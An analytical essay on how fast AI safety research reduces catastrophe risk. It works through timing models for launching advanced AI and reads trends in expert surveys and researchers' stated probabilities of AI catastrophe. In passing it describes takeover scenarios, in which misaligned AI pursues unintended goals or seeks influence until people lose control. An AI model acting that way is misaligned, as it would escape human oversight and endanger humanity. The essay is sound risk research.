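# Trends in Expert Estimates of AI Catastrophe as Evidence of How Fast Research Reduces the Risk

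## Why anyone wants a yearly rate of risk reduction

The risk-reduction rate, k, is the proportion by which safety work lowers the danger of launching advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for each year the launch is delayed. If k is 10%, a launch that carries a 20% chance of disaster today would carry about 18% next year and a little over 16% the year after. Models of the best launch date need a value for k, but no one has measured it.

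An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. Many people who build or study AI think that systems far more capable than humans could cause one, for instance by pursuing goals their developers never intended, with nobody able to stop them. Many of the same people expect such systems, if safe, to cure diseases and help prevent wars and pandemics. Whoever is able to launch such a system therefore has to decide when to do it. Launching now means accepting today's level of risk, while waiting gives safety researchers more time but leaves the world facing its other dangers without the help a safe system could have given.

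In July 2026 Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay urging the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at practically everything. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, describes several ways a government could hold its own companies back, including a rule that a company must incur less than 1% existential risk a month. The basic case for holding back, according to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is that safety progress takes time. k measures how much safety a given amount of time produces.

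### A minimal timing model

The simplest formal treatment of the problem is a 2021 model by Binder, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists among earlier work. It describes a tradeoff between two dangers. The background hazard, d, is the yearly probability of catastrophe from other causes before the launch. The transition risk, R(T), is the probability that a launch at date T itself causes an existential catastrophe. A successful launch permanently ends the background hazard, and the only aim is to maximize the probability of reaching that outcome.

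To reach the good ending, humanity has to get through the wait and then through the launch. The chance of getting through T years is exp(−dT), and the chance that the launch then goes well is 1 − R(T). Multiplying them gives the chance of success:

exp(−dT) × (1 − R(T))

Now suppose that date T has come and someone proposes to wait one more year. (Strictly it should be an instant, but for small rates a year is close enough.) The extra year lowers the transition risk by k × R(T). It also brings a chance d that something else destroys civilisation first, and this is a loss only in the cases where the launch would have gone well, a fraction 1 − R(T) of the total. So waiting pays as long as

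k × R(T) > d × (1 − R(T))

Solving for R(T) gives R(T) > d/(k + d). Once the transition risk has fallen to d/(k + d), further delay no longer helps and humanity should launch. At that point the odds of a bad launch against a good one are d to k, so the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

If the risk falls by a steady proportion, R(T) = R(0) × exp(−kT), and the time it takes to reach the threshold is

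T = (1/k) × ln( R(0) × (k + d) / d )

Take a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a starting transition risk of 20%. Launching on the first day then succeeds with probability 80%. The table gives the best policy for different values of k. (These are continuous rates, so that 10% means a fall of about 9.5% over a full year.)

| k, per year | Risk at which to launch | Wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
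| 50% | 0.2% | 9 years | 98.9% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96.1% |
| 2% | 4.8% | 72 years | 88.6% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 79 years | 84.0% |
| 0.5% | 16.7% | 36 years | 80.3% |
| 0.1% | 50% | none | 80.0% |

A planner who thinks k is 10% should wait about thirty years and launch at a risk of about 1%. One who thinks it is 1% should wait about seventy-nine years and launch at about 9%, and will gain only four percentage points by waiting. If k is below 0.4% a year, the planner should not wait at all, because research then reduces the risk too slowly to offset the background hazard. The longest wait is about eighty years, when k is a little over 1%.

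A mistake about k can lead to a harmful policy. Suppose a government believes k is 10% and bans any launch until the risk falls to 1%. If k is really 1%, that takes about 300 years, and by then the background hazard has reduced the chance of success to 73%, which is lower than it would have been with a launch on the first day.

The value of d is also uncertain, but the waiting time is less sensitive to it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that humanity's natural hazard is below one in 870,000 a year, based on the record of large natural disasters and the survival of other mammal species. If d is around 0.1%, then, almost all of it comes from human-made dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens. With k at 10%, lowering d from 0.1% to the natural bound, an 870-fold change, would lengthen the wait from thirty years to about ninety-eight.

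Waiting forever is no solution, however small d is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a civilisation that stagnates at a constant positive hazard is certain to meet catastrophe eventually. At 0.1% a year, half of all such civilisations would be gone in about 700 years. They also consider technologies that each carry a fixed risk when someone first tries them, whenever that happens. Trying these technologies earlier or later doesn't change the total risk, which is the case k = 0.

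Different actors can put different values on d. A government that cares above all about its own survival, and fears a war, might set it at 1%. With k at 10%, its threshold is 9%, so from a starting risk of 20% it would launch after about eight years, whereas humanity as a whole should wait thirty. A new safety technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 5% would bring it below the government's threshold but leave it well above the 1% threshold that would suit everyone else. The technique may therefore lead to a launch that would otherwise have come later and at lower risk.

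### Bostrom's version and the people it counts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks the same question on behalf of people alive now. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether, and when, to have a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient at once. Waiting may allow a better surgeon to turn up, but the disease can kill the patient in the meantime.

In Bostrom's basic model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, a mortality hazard of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year. A successful launch permanently lowers everyone's mortality to about that of a healthy 20-year-old, which raises life expectancy to 1,400 years. If the choice were between launching today and never launching, a launch with probability x of killing everyone would lengthen the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

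Few people think those are the only two options, so Bostrom adds safety progress. The risk starts at some level and falls by a fixed fraction each year. He does not estimate that fraction. His main table simply runs through seven values, from no progress at all to 99% a year, and he remarks that some of the extremes are perhaps unrealistic. For a starting risk of 20%, the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted online gives these answers:

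| Assumed yearly fall in risk | Best delay from a 20% starting risk |
|---|---|
| 0%, 0.1% or 1% | launch at once |
| 10% | 8.1 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months |

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. If progress is slow, each year of waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the lives lost in that year. A short wait removes most of the risk when progress is fast, so there is no reason to wait longer. Long delays are best at rates in between, and only when the starting risk is high. With a starting risk of 80%, the best wait is about 14 years if the risk falls by either 1% or 10% a year, but 4.6 years if it falls by 50%. If the starting risk is 99% and there is no progress at all, in the model it is best never to launch. In Binder's model, too, the best wait rises and then falls as progress gets faster, as the first table shows.

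Yet for a starting risk of 20% and k at 10%, Binder's model recommends waiting thirty years and Bostrom's eight months. The models differ in whose survival they count. For somebody alive today, the background hazard includes old age and illness, which at 2.5% a year are 25 times as large as the 0.1% in the worked example. Putting d = 2.5% and k = 10% into Binder's formula gives a threshold of exactly 20%, the same as the starting risk, so there is almost no reason to wait. For someone who also counts future generations, only the hazard to the species as a whole is a reason to hurry, because individual deaths do not end humanity while others are being born. A failed launch, however, would eliminate every later generation along with the present one. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, Bostrom's formula recommends launching while the risk is still 32%, whereas Binder's threshold,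 with d at 0.1%, is about 2%.

Bostrom acknowledges this restriction. He had planned to analyse the timing in terms of humanity's long-run survival too, but postponed that because the paper was already long. He also warns that other factors must be considered before anyone can say which date is best overall. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

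Later in the paper, Bostrom drops the constant rate. Until a deployable system exists, safety researchers can study only its precursors, and he has the risk falling by 5% or 10% a year. Once they have the real system, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, then 25% for a year, 5% or 10% for five more years, and 2% from then on. These figures are also assumptions. They lead to his advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment. If this pattern is roughly right, there is no single k to find, and a rate measured before the system existed would be a poor guide to how much a pause before full deployment could reduce the risk.

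### Where the numbers have come from so far

Other models of delay also assume their rates. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds a pause for safety work to a model by the economist Charles Jones, and assumes that each year of pause cuts the yearly risk of running an AI system by 10% or 20%. At the lower rate, a five-year pause reduces that risk from 1% a year to 0.6%. Houlden offers no evidence for either rate and advises against taking the results literally.

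The economist Gan is the most explicit about the gap, writing in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. Gan then derives a working figure from other people's judgments. The AI Futures Project had put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if companies went at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts, and at about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats the second case as a twelve-month pause at the start. A cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − exp(−H), so 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386 and 40% to 0.511. For a year of research to account for the drop, each month must remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

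Compounded over the year, that cuts the hazard by 64%. The probability itself falls by 47%, from 75% to 40%, and this is the figure comparable with k. Both figures are several times the 10% that appears so often in the other models. Gan does not present the fit as an estimate, and using it as one would be a mistake, because it rests on two judgments by a single group and on Gan's decision to treat a system of regulation as a pause. The companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, likewise describes its results as a scenario built from risk judgments.

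The policy conclusions still depend on the figure. Gan considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly hazard under a ceiling and, for fear of a rival, to delay no stage of development by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Even if a company put all its computing power into safety research, reducing the hazard to the ceiling at the fitted rate would take 17.2 months, and the deadline allows 30. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fit assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

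### Reading the rate off people's opinions

Models already base their level of risk on surveys. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which examines when pausing would be in rival states' own interest, uses a catastrophe risk of 15%. It justifies this figure with surveys of AI researchers, in which the median estimate for extinction was around 5% and between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad. None of the cited surveys produced the 15% figure, which is a choice from within a wide range.

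If surveys can supply the level, perhaps a series of them can supply the slope. The reasoning is that safety research, if it works, makes AI less dangerous, that well-informed people notice, and that the probabilities they give for catastrophe therefore come down. The rate at which they come down would then be an estimate of k. With a stated probability p₁ in one year and p₂ some n years later, the calculation is

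k ≈ ln(p₁/p₂) / n

so that a fall from 10% to 8% over four years would give about 5.6% a year. The proposal has the great attraction that the data exist. It also has an obvious weak point, since a forecaster who expected the research all along has no reason to lower the estimate when it arrives.

The data are elicited estimates, which are probabilities that people state when asked. Nobody can calculate these probabilities from observed frequencies, because there are no past launches of superintelligence to count. Surveys put the same questions to a large group, as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI has done since 2016 with researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals, but the respondents may change between rounds. Panels avoid this by returning to the same people. Some panels include superforecasters, whom organisers have picked for their strong record in forecasting tournaments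 on short-term questions. Researchers, executives and commentators also give figures in interviews and posts, often under the name p(doom), an informal term for a person's probability of AI catastrophe. Speakers differ on what counts as doom and by when it would have to happen.

The apparent trend in these estimates can depend on whether a report gives the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 15.6%. If the person who answered 60% lowers their answer to 30% and nobody else changes theirs, the mean falls by more than a third, to 9.6%, while the median stays at 5%. Answers about AI catastrophe are often lopsided in this way, with many small numbers and a few very large ones.

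The horizon is the period that a question covers. Some questions run to a fixed date such as 2100, so their horizon shrinks each year. Someone who believed the hazard was a constant 0.1% a year would answer 8.1% in 2016 and 7.1% in 2026. The formula above would then give a k of 1.2% a year, even though safety research caused none of the decline. A question about the next hundred years avoids this problem because its horizon stays the same length, though its end date moves with every round.

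A conditional estimate is a probability that assumes something else happens, such as advanced AI arriving by 2030. Transition risk, R(T), is conditional because it is the chance of catastrophe given a launch at T. Many questions are instead about the overall chance of an AI catastrophe within some horizon, which depends on both how dangerous the technology is and how likely it is to arrive in time. Suppose someone thinks advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does arrive, a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. Their answer should be 10%. If they later become certain that it will arrive, and also decide that research has reduced the danger from 20% to 15%, their answer rises to 15%. The formula for k would then give a negative number, even though the research had worked.

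## Surveys of machine-learning researchers, 2016 to 2024

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) provides the longest run of answers to a nearly constant question. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in each of the first three rounds, but the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. An estimate of k from these answers can therefore be zero or nearly 40% a year, depending on whether it uses the median or the mean.

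### The question

ESPAI asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, leaving aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The survey's example of an extremely good effect is rapid growth in human flourishing, and its example of an extremely bad one is human extinction.

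The question has no end date and is conditional on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) being developed, so neither a shorter forecast period nor respondents' growing confidence that HLMI will arrive should affect the trend.

The answers are therefore closer to the transition risk, R(T), than most published figures are, but they do not specify T. Each respondent has some arrival date for HLMI in mind, and the survey's combined forecast of that date moved earlier by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023.

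"Extremely bad" is also a loose category that could include disasters short of existential catastrophe. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) argues that much of the category probably means extinction or something close, because separate questions about extinction and permanent disempowerment produced medians of 5% and 10%.

### The four rounds

The organisers changed the questions very little between rounds. *2022 AI expert survey results*, a forum post about the second round, describes that survey as matching the first as closely as was practical, apart from a couple of additions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists almost all the third round's questions as identical to those of both earlier surveys.

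In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited only authors from two large machine-learning conferences to take its surveys: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The 2022 invitations went to a random half of the people who had published there the year before. In October 2023, the organisers added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and tried to reach every author.

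Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected about 21,800 names for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. The invitation offered $50 for taking part and described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with a particular interest in risk. They received 2,778 responses.

The table gives the answers on extremely bad outcomes. A dash marks a missing figure.

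| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | 2016 | summer | October | 2024 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Venues | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | six | leading AI venues |
| Response rate | above 15% | 17% | 15% | – |
| Median probability | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Mean probability | – | 14% | 9% | – |
| Share answering 10% or more | – | 48% | 38% | – |
| Share answering 50% or more | 3% | 9% | – | – |

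Not all participants answered this question; 559 did in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives the same median for the first round as for 2023 and describes the first round's response rate as somewhat higher.

The table has no risk figures for 2024. AI Impacts announced that survey's results in 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the announcement gives no probability of an extremely bad outcome. Its full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which doesn't show whether the researchers thought it more or less unsafe than in 2023. Any trend drawn from the table therefore stops in October 2023.

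### How little the median can register

The median estimate was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the formula for k gives zero for both intervals. A naive reading is that seven years of safety research had no effect on the danger.

But the median of these answers is a coarse measure. People tend to give round numbers, so many answer exactly 5% or 10% and few choose anything in between. The median stays at 5% as long as the middle respondent gives that answer, however much the other answers change.

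In 2022 the median answer was at least 5% but below 10%, and 48% of the 559 respondents answered 10% or more. If about a dozen more had done so, the median would have risen to about 10%. The formula would then have shown the danger growing by 12% a year from 2016 to 2022 and shrinking by 59% a year from 2022 to 2023. A shift that small would not have moved the median out of this range in 2023, when about 42% of answers were below 5%, 20% were at least 5% but below 10%, and 38% were 10% or more. The share answering 10% or more had fallen by ten percentage points since 2022 without changing the median.

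Other ESPAI medians have been just as steady. Respondents estimated how likely it is that global technological progress would speed up dramatically after HLMI. In all three rounds, the median was 20% for a speed-up within two years and 80% for one within thirty years. The median probability that machines would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI was also the same in every round, at 10%. For thirty years, it rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and then stayed there.

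These figures did not change through 2023, even though researchers had just brought forward their forecast for HLMI by more than a decade. An unchanged median is therefore the usual result for this kind of question, and only weak evidence that opinion about the danger stayed the same.

### What lies behind the fall in the mean

Grace and colleagues confirm the fall in the mean, from 14% to 9.0%. Fourteen months separated the two surveys, so the naive rate is

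k ≈ ln(14/9) / (14/12) ≈ 0.38

or 38% a year. (Treating the interval as a single year would give 44%.) Applying the same formula to other summaries of the answers gives quite different rates:

| Summary of the answers | Interval | Change | Naive k, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2016 to 2022 | 5% to 5% | 0% |
| Median | 2022 to 2023 | 5% to 5% | 0% |
| Mean | 2022 to 2023 | 14% to 9% | 38% |
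| Share answering 10% or more | 2022 to 2023 | 48% to 38% | 20% |
| Share answering 50% or more | 2016 to 2022 | 3% to 9% | −18% |

The last two rows give shares of people, not probabilities of catastrophe, so they can't be used as estimates of k. But they show how much the direction and size of a trend depend on which part of the distribution one looks at.

In the worked example of Binder's model, a planner would launch at once if k were zero, but would wait about eleven years if k were 38%, until the risk had fallen to roughly 0.3%.

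The higher rate, 38% a year, cannot have held since the first survey, because the mean would have had to start at 136% in 2016 to reach 14% in 2022. At best, that rate describes an unusual fourteen months.

In those months, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, two open letters about the dangers of AI were widely publicised, and the United States, Britain and the European Union made their first moves towards regulation. It is not clear that researchers did enough safety work in that time to remove a third of the danger.

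The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Answers to ESPAI's questions about extinction had standard deviations of between 22 and 26 percentage points. If answers about extremely bad outcomes varied about as much, the difference between the two means would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. The actual difference is 5 points, more than four times as large.

The wider choice of venues is a more plausible explanation, since authors at the four added venues might have been less worried. The best test would compare only NeurIPS and ICML authors in both years. Grace and colleagues compared this group with the rest of the 2023 sample and found that their opinions were very similar where they checked.

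That counts against the explanation, which requires a large gap between venues. Suppose NeurIPS and ICML authors made up two-fifths of the 2023 respondents and still gave a mean of 14%. The others would have had to average less than 6% to bring the overall mean down to 9%, and few people would call 14% and 6% very similar. If the resemblance does extend to this question, the mean among NeurIPS and ICML authors also fell to somewhere near 9%. But the remark covers only the comparisons the researchers made, so it makes a fall within those two venues likely but doesn't show how large it was.

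Even a real fall in the mean for "extremely bad" may not reflect progress in safety. The five answers have to add up to 100%, so any probability respondents took from "extremely bad" had to go to other outcomes. In 2022 the mean answers were 24% for extremely good, 26% for on balance good, 18% for neutral, 17% for on balance bad and 14% for extremely bad. In 2023 the mean for extremely good also fell slightly, so respondents had moved away from both extremes and towards the middle. If researchers had come to believe that safety work was making disaster less likely, one would expect the extremely good outcome to gain some of that probability, or at least not to lose any.

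Such a shift can happen without anyone changing their mind about safety. In the 2023 survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

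People differ, in other words, in how dramatic they expect the effects of HLMI to be, as well as in whether they expect good or bad ones. If a new sample contains fewer people who expect dramatic effects, the means for both extremes go down together. (A respondent could also believe that strict regulation would prevent both disasters and great benefits, but that would be a judgment about regulation more than about research.)

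The same respondents showed little sign of believing that research was quickly solving the problem. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, slightly more than in 2022. The survey also asked about the alignment problem, which it described as the difficulty of getting advanced AI to do what people want when it may instead do exactly what they ask for. Of those who answered, 57% thought this problem was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. People with these views could still think the danger has shrunk, but it would be surprising if they thought it had fallen by a third in just over a year.

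The fall also did not extend to the two questions that asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment in both years, where the means barely moved. If respondents had concluded that AI was a third less dangerous, their answers to those questions should have dropped too.

### The growth of very high answers

By contrast, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance tripled between 2016 and 2022, from 3% to 9%. AI Impacts singled this out as the most notable difference between the two surveys. Both shares represent small numbers of people. At most 352 researchers answered in 2016, so 3% is about ten people, and 9% of the 559 who answered in 2022 is about fifty.

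The group made up less than a tenth of respondents but contributed almost a third of the 2022 mean. Each member gave an answer of 50% or more, so together they contributed at least 4.5 of the mean's 14 percentage points.

The mean therefore probably rose between 2016 and 2022. If the extra six people in every hundred who gave very high answers would otherwise have answered 5%, and nobody else's answers changed, the growth of this group added at least 2.7 points to the mean, which would put the 2016 mean at about 11% or lower. The mean would then have fallen by no more than about 3% a year between 2016 and 2023, when it was 9%. That is less than a tenth of the rate calculated from the last two surveys. The 2022 survey may have been a high point, in which case a trend that starts there exaggerates any fall.

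Other figures from 2023 support this reading. In 2022, 9% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more. A year later, an answer of 25% was enough to be among the most pessimistic tenth, so very high answers had evidently become rarer. If the share answering 50% or more fell back to its 2016 level of 3%, and people answering 5% took the place of those lost from that group, that alone would account for more than half of the five-point fall in the mean.

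These results don't show that any individual became more or less worried, because each survey drew a new sample from a new set of published authors. The fifty or so people who gave very high answers in 2022 may not have taken part in 2016 or 2023. A change of a few percentage points in the share of very worried researchers who reply is enough to produce most of the movement in the mean.

### A lower figure in 2019

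In 2019, between the first two rounds of the series, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. They asked about human-level machine intelligence, which they defined as machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The median respondent gave a 2% probability to an extremely bad outcome.

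The 2019 figure is better read as a sign of how much the median can move when a similar group gets a slightly different question than as part of the same trend as the ESPAI medians. Zhang and colleagues asked about a somewhat less demanding kind of AI, which may seem less dangerous, and a different team ran the survey. The answers are also so small that a drop of three percentage points more than halves the median. If the figure were added to the ESPAI medians, the danger would appear to fall by 31% a year from 2016 to 2019, then grow by 31% a year until it returned to its 2016 level in 2022. It is hard to think of any discovery in safety research that could have caused such a fall, or any setback that could have caused such a rise.

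The ESPAI series is level from 2016 to 2023. The median did not change, and the fall in the mean after 2022 probably reversed an earlier rise, at least in part.

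## What safety researchers have said, in surveys and in public

ESPAI surveys machine-learning researchers in general, most of whom do not work on safety. Safety researchers would be the first to notice if their research was making AI less dangerous, so a fall in their estimates would be stronger evidence that it was. In surveys of people who study the risk, the median estimate rose from 5% in 2008 to 10% in 2020 and 25% in 2026, though the organisers asked about a different outcome each time. Joe Carlsmith and Paul Christiano, two researchers who have published estimates in more than one year, have also become more worried.

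### Four surveys

The earliest figures come from a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal questionnaire in which participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answer for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI was 5%. The median for AI killing at least a billion people was also 5%, which suggests participants thought that an AI able to kill so many would go on to kill everyone. For nuclear war, by contrast, the medians were 10% for a billion deaths and 1% for extinction. The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

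The participants had come to discuss all kinds of global disaster, so many were probably not AI specialists. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people answered. They also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the true medians may have been lower.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll from 2012 and 2013 that resembles ESPAI more closely. Müller and Bostrom approached 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. Their question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence was almost the same as ESPAI's, with "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" as the worst of the five outcomes. However, their definition of the technology was less demanding, since a machine only had to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

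| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 18% |

The overall mean of 18% depends heavily on who replied. The two conference groups gave the highest figures and also had the highest response rates, perhaps because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the events. If everyone had replied, and the non-respondents had answered like the others in their group, the mean would have been about 12%.

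None of these groups consisted of safety researchers. The first survey aimed at them took place in August 2020. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021) sent questions to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 (56%) replied. They mainly wanted to learn which kinds of catastrophe researchers found most likely, and their published summary leaves out the overall level of risk. One of the organisers had given that figure shortly before, in a comment under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Rob Bensinger's report on a separate 2021 survey that found higher estimates.

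The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time, was 10%, and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%. The definition covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including those caused by misuse or AI-driven wars, and futures in which people survive but fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

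The most recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

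| Survey | Outcome | Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Extinction caused by superintelligent AI | to 2100 | 5% | – |
| 2008 | Extinction from any cause | to 2100 | 19% | – |
| 2012–13 | Existential catastrophe, given high-level machine intelligence | no end date | – | 18% |
| 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | no end date | 10% | 23% |
| 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 50 years | 5% | 12% |
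| 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | to 2100 | 25% | 34% |

### Which surveys can be compared

The 2020 and 2026 surveys both reached people who work on existential risk. The median rose from 10% to 25% in the five and a half years between them. If the two medians were comparable, that rise would give a k of −17% a year, meaning that the danger had grown quickly despite the research.

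But the summit's organisers asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause, without mentioning AI. In the 2008 survey, the medians were 19% for all causes and 5% for AI, which leaves nearly 15% for everything else. Someone who accepted that 15% and the 2020 median of 10% for AI would have put the total at about 23%, almost the summit's median, without having changed their mind about AI since 2020.

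The survey can't show how much of the 25% comes from AI, though most attendees probably had AI in mind. One wrote that they could not see how humans would keep control of something far more capable and intelligent than themselves, but another expected most of the danger to come from the effects of technology in general, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Attendees also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. At least one would not include a future in which humans as they exist today were gone but considered human preferences still had a major influence.

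The closest match for the summit question is the 2008 question about extinction from all causes, which also covered the period to 2100. The median rose from 19% to 25% in seventeen and a half years, a k of −1.6% a year. This small rise is hard to interpret because the 2026 question added permanent disempowerment, which should raise the answers, but covered 74 years instead of 92, which should lower them.

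Müller and Bostrom's poll and ESPAI are the two surveys with the most similar wording. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors in the poll, taken together, gave the worst outcome a mean probability of 7%. ESPAI's means were 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. The 7% figure comes from only 55 people, so if their answers varied as widely as those of ESPAI's respondents, its standard error is about three percentage points. The difference between 7% and 9% could therefore easily be due to chance. This comparison supports the other ESPAI results, which show roughly level estimates, but it concerns AI researchers in general rather than safety researchers in particular.

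Few other surveys of safety specialists were available. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) listed only two as of May 2023, one by Carlier and colleagues and one by Bensinger. Answers from attendees of the 2023 Summit on Existential Security to the question used in 2026 would make a much better comparison than any of these surveys.

The one hint of a decline comes from a comment under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum page for a report by Carlsmith. The commenter recalled a judgment from September 2017, based partly on private correspondence, that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign more than a 10% chance to a permanent and drastic loss of the future's value because of unsolved technical problems. If that was right, the typical safety researcher's estimate was above 10% in 2017, and the 2020 median of 10% was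 slightly lower, even though the 2020 definition was broader. But one person's impression of what colleagues would say is much weaker evidence than a survey of them. The same commenter quoted the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe, even existential catastrophe within 100 years at between 1% and 10%.

### The scenario most researchers downgraded

In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. In this scenario, named after Bostrom's 2014 book, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world.

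Carlier and colleagues suggest that this fall occurred because respondents had come to think other kinds of catastrophe were more likely to happen first, although successful research would be expected to produce a similar fall. When the respondents started, the "Superintelligence" scenario had few alternatives. Almost all the others became prominent only in the last four years or so before the survey results appeared. In one, many AI systems learn to seek influence and later fail together. In another, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure until people gradually lose their say over the future.

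Suppose a researcher gave AI catastrophe a 10% chance in 2015 and thought it could happen only in the way Bostrom described. In 2020 the researcher still says 10% but divides it equally among six scenarios, so the estimate for Bostrom's scenario, "Superintelligence", falls to 1.7%. The formula then gives a k of 36% a year, although the researcher thinks AI is as dangerous as before.

Respondents spread their estimates widely across scenarios. Asked to assume that an AI catastrophe had occurred, they gave each of five named scenarios a median probability between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" a median of 20%. Their median confidence in these answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 (picking at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

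The 2026 summit survey is similarly hard to interpret. Attendees leaned very slightly towards spending fewer resources on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI, with an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2. Asked to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% included technical safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen. These answers may just mean that other areas get too little money now, rather than that attendees thought the technical problem was nearly under control. Memos they wrote for the event show that they disagreed about the technical problem. Some thought developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour in recent models, while others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence at higher levels of capability.

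### Christiano's estimates from 2019 to 2026

Christiano has given more figures that can be dated than most people in the field. He led alignment work at OpenAI, later worked on AI safety for the US government, and joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September 2026.

| Date | Outcome | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Loss of the future's expected value through failure to align AI | 10% | no end date |
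| December 2021 | Loss of the future's expected value through failure to align AI | 10% or 20% | no end date |
| 2023 | AI takeover | 22% | no end date |
| 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | 46% | within 10 years of powerful AI |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 4% | 1 year |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 15% | 3 years |
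| November 2026 | AI takeover | nearer 10% than 1% | 1 year |

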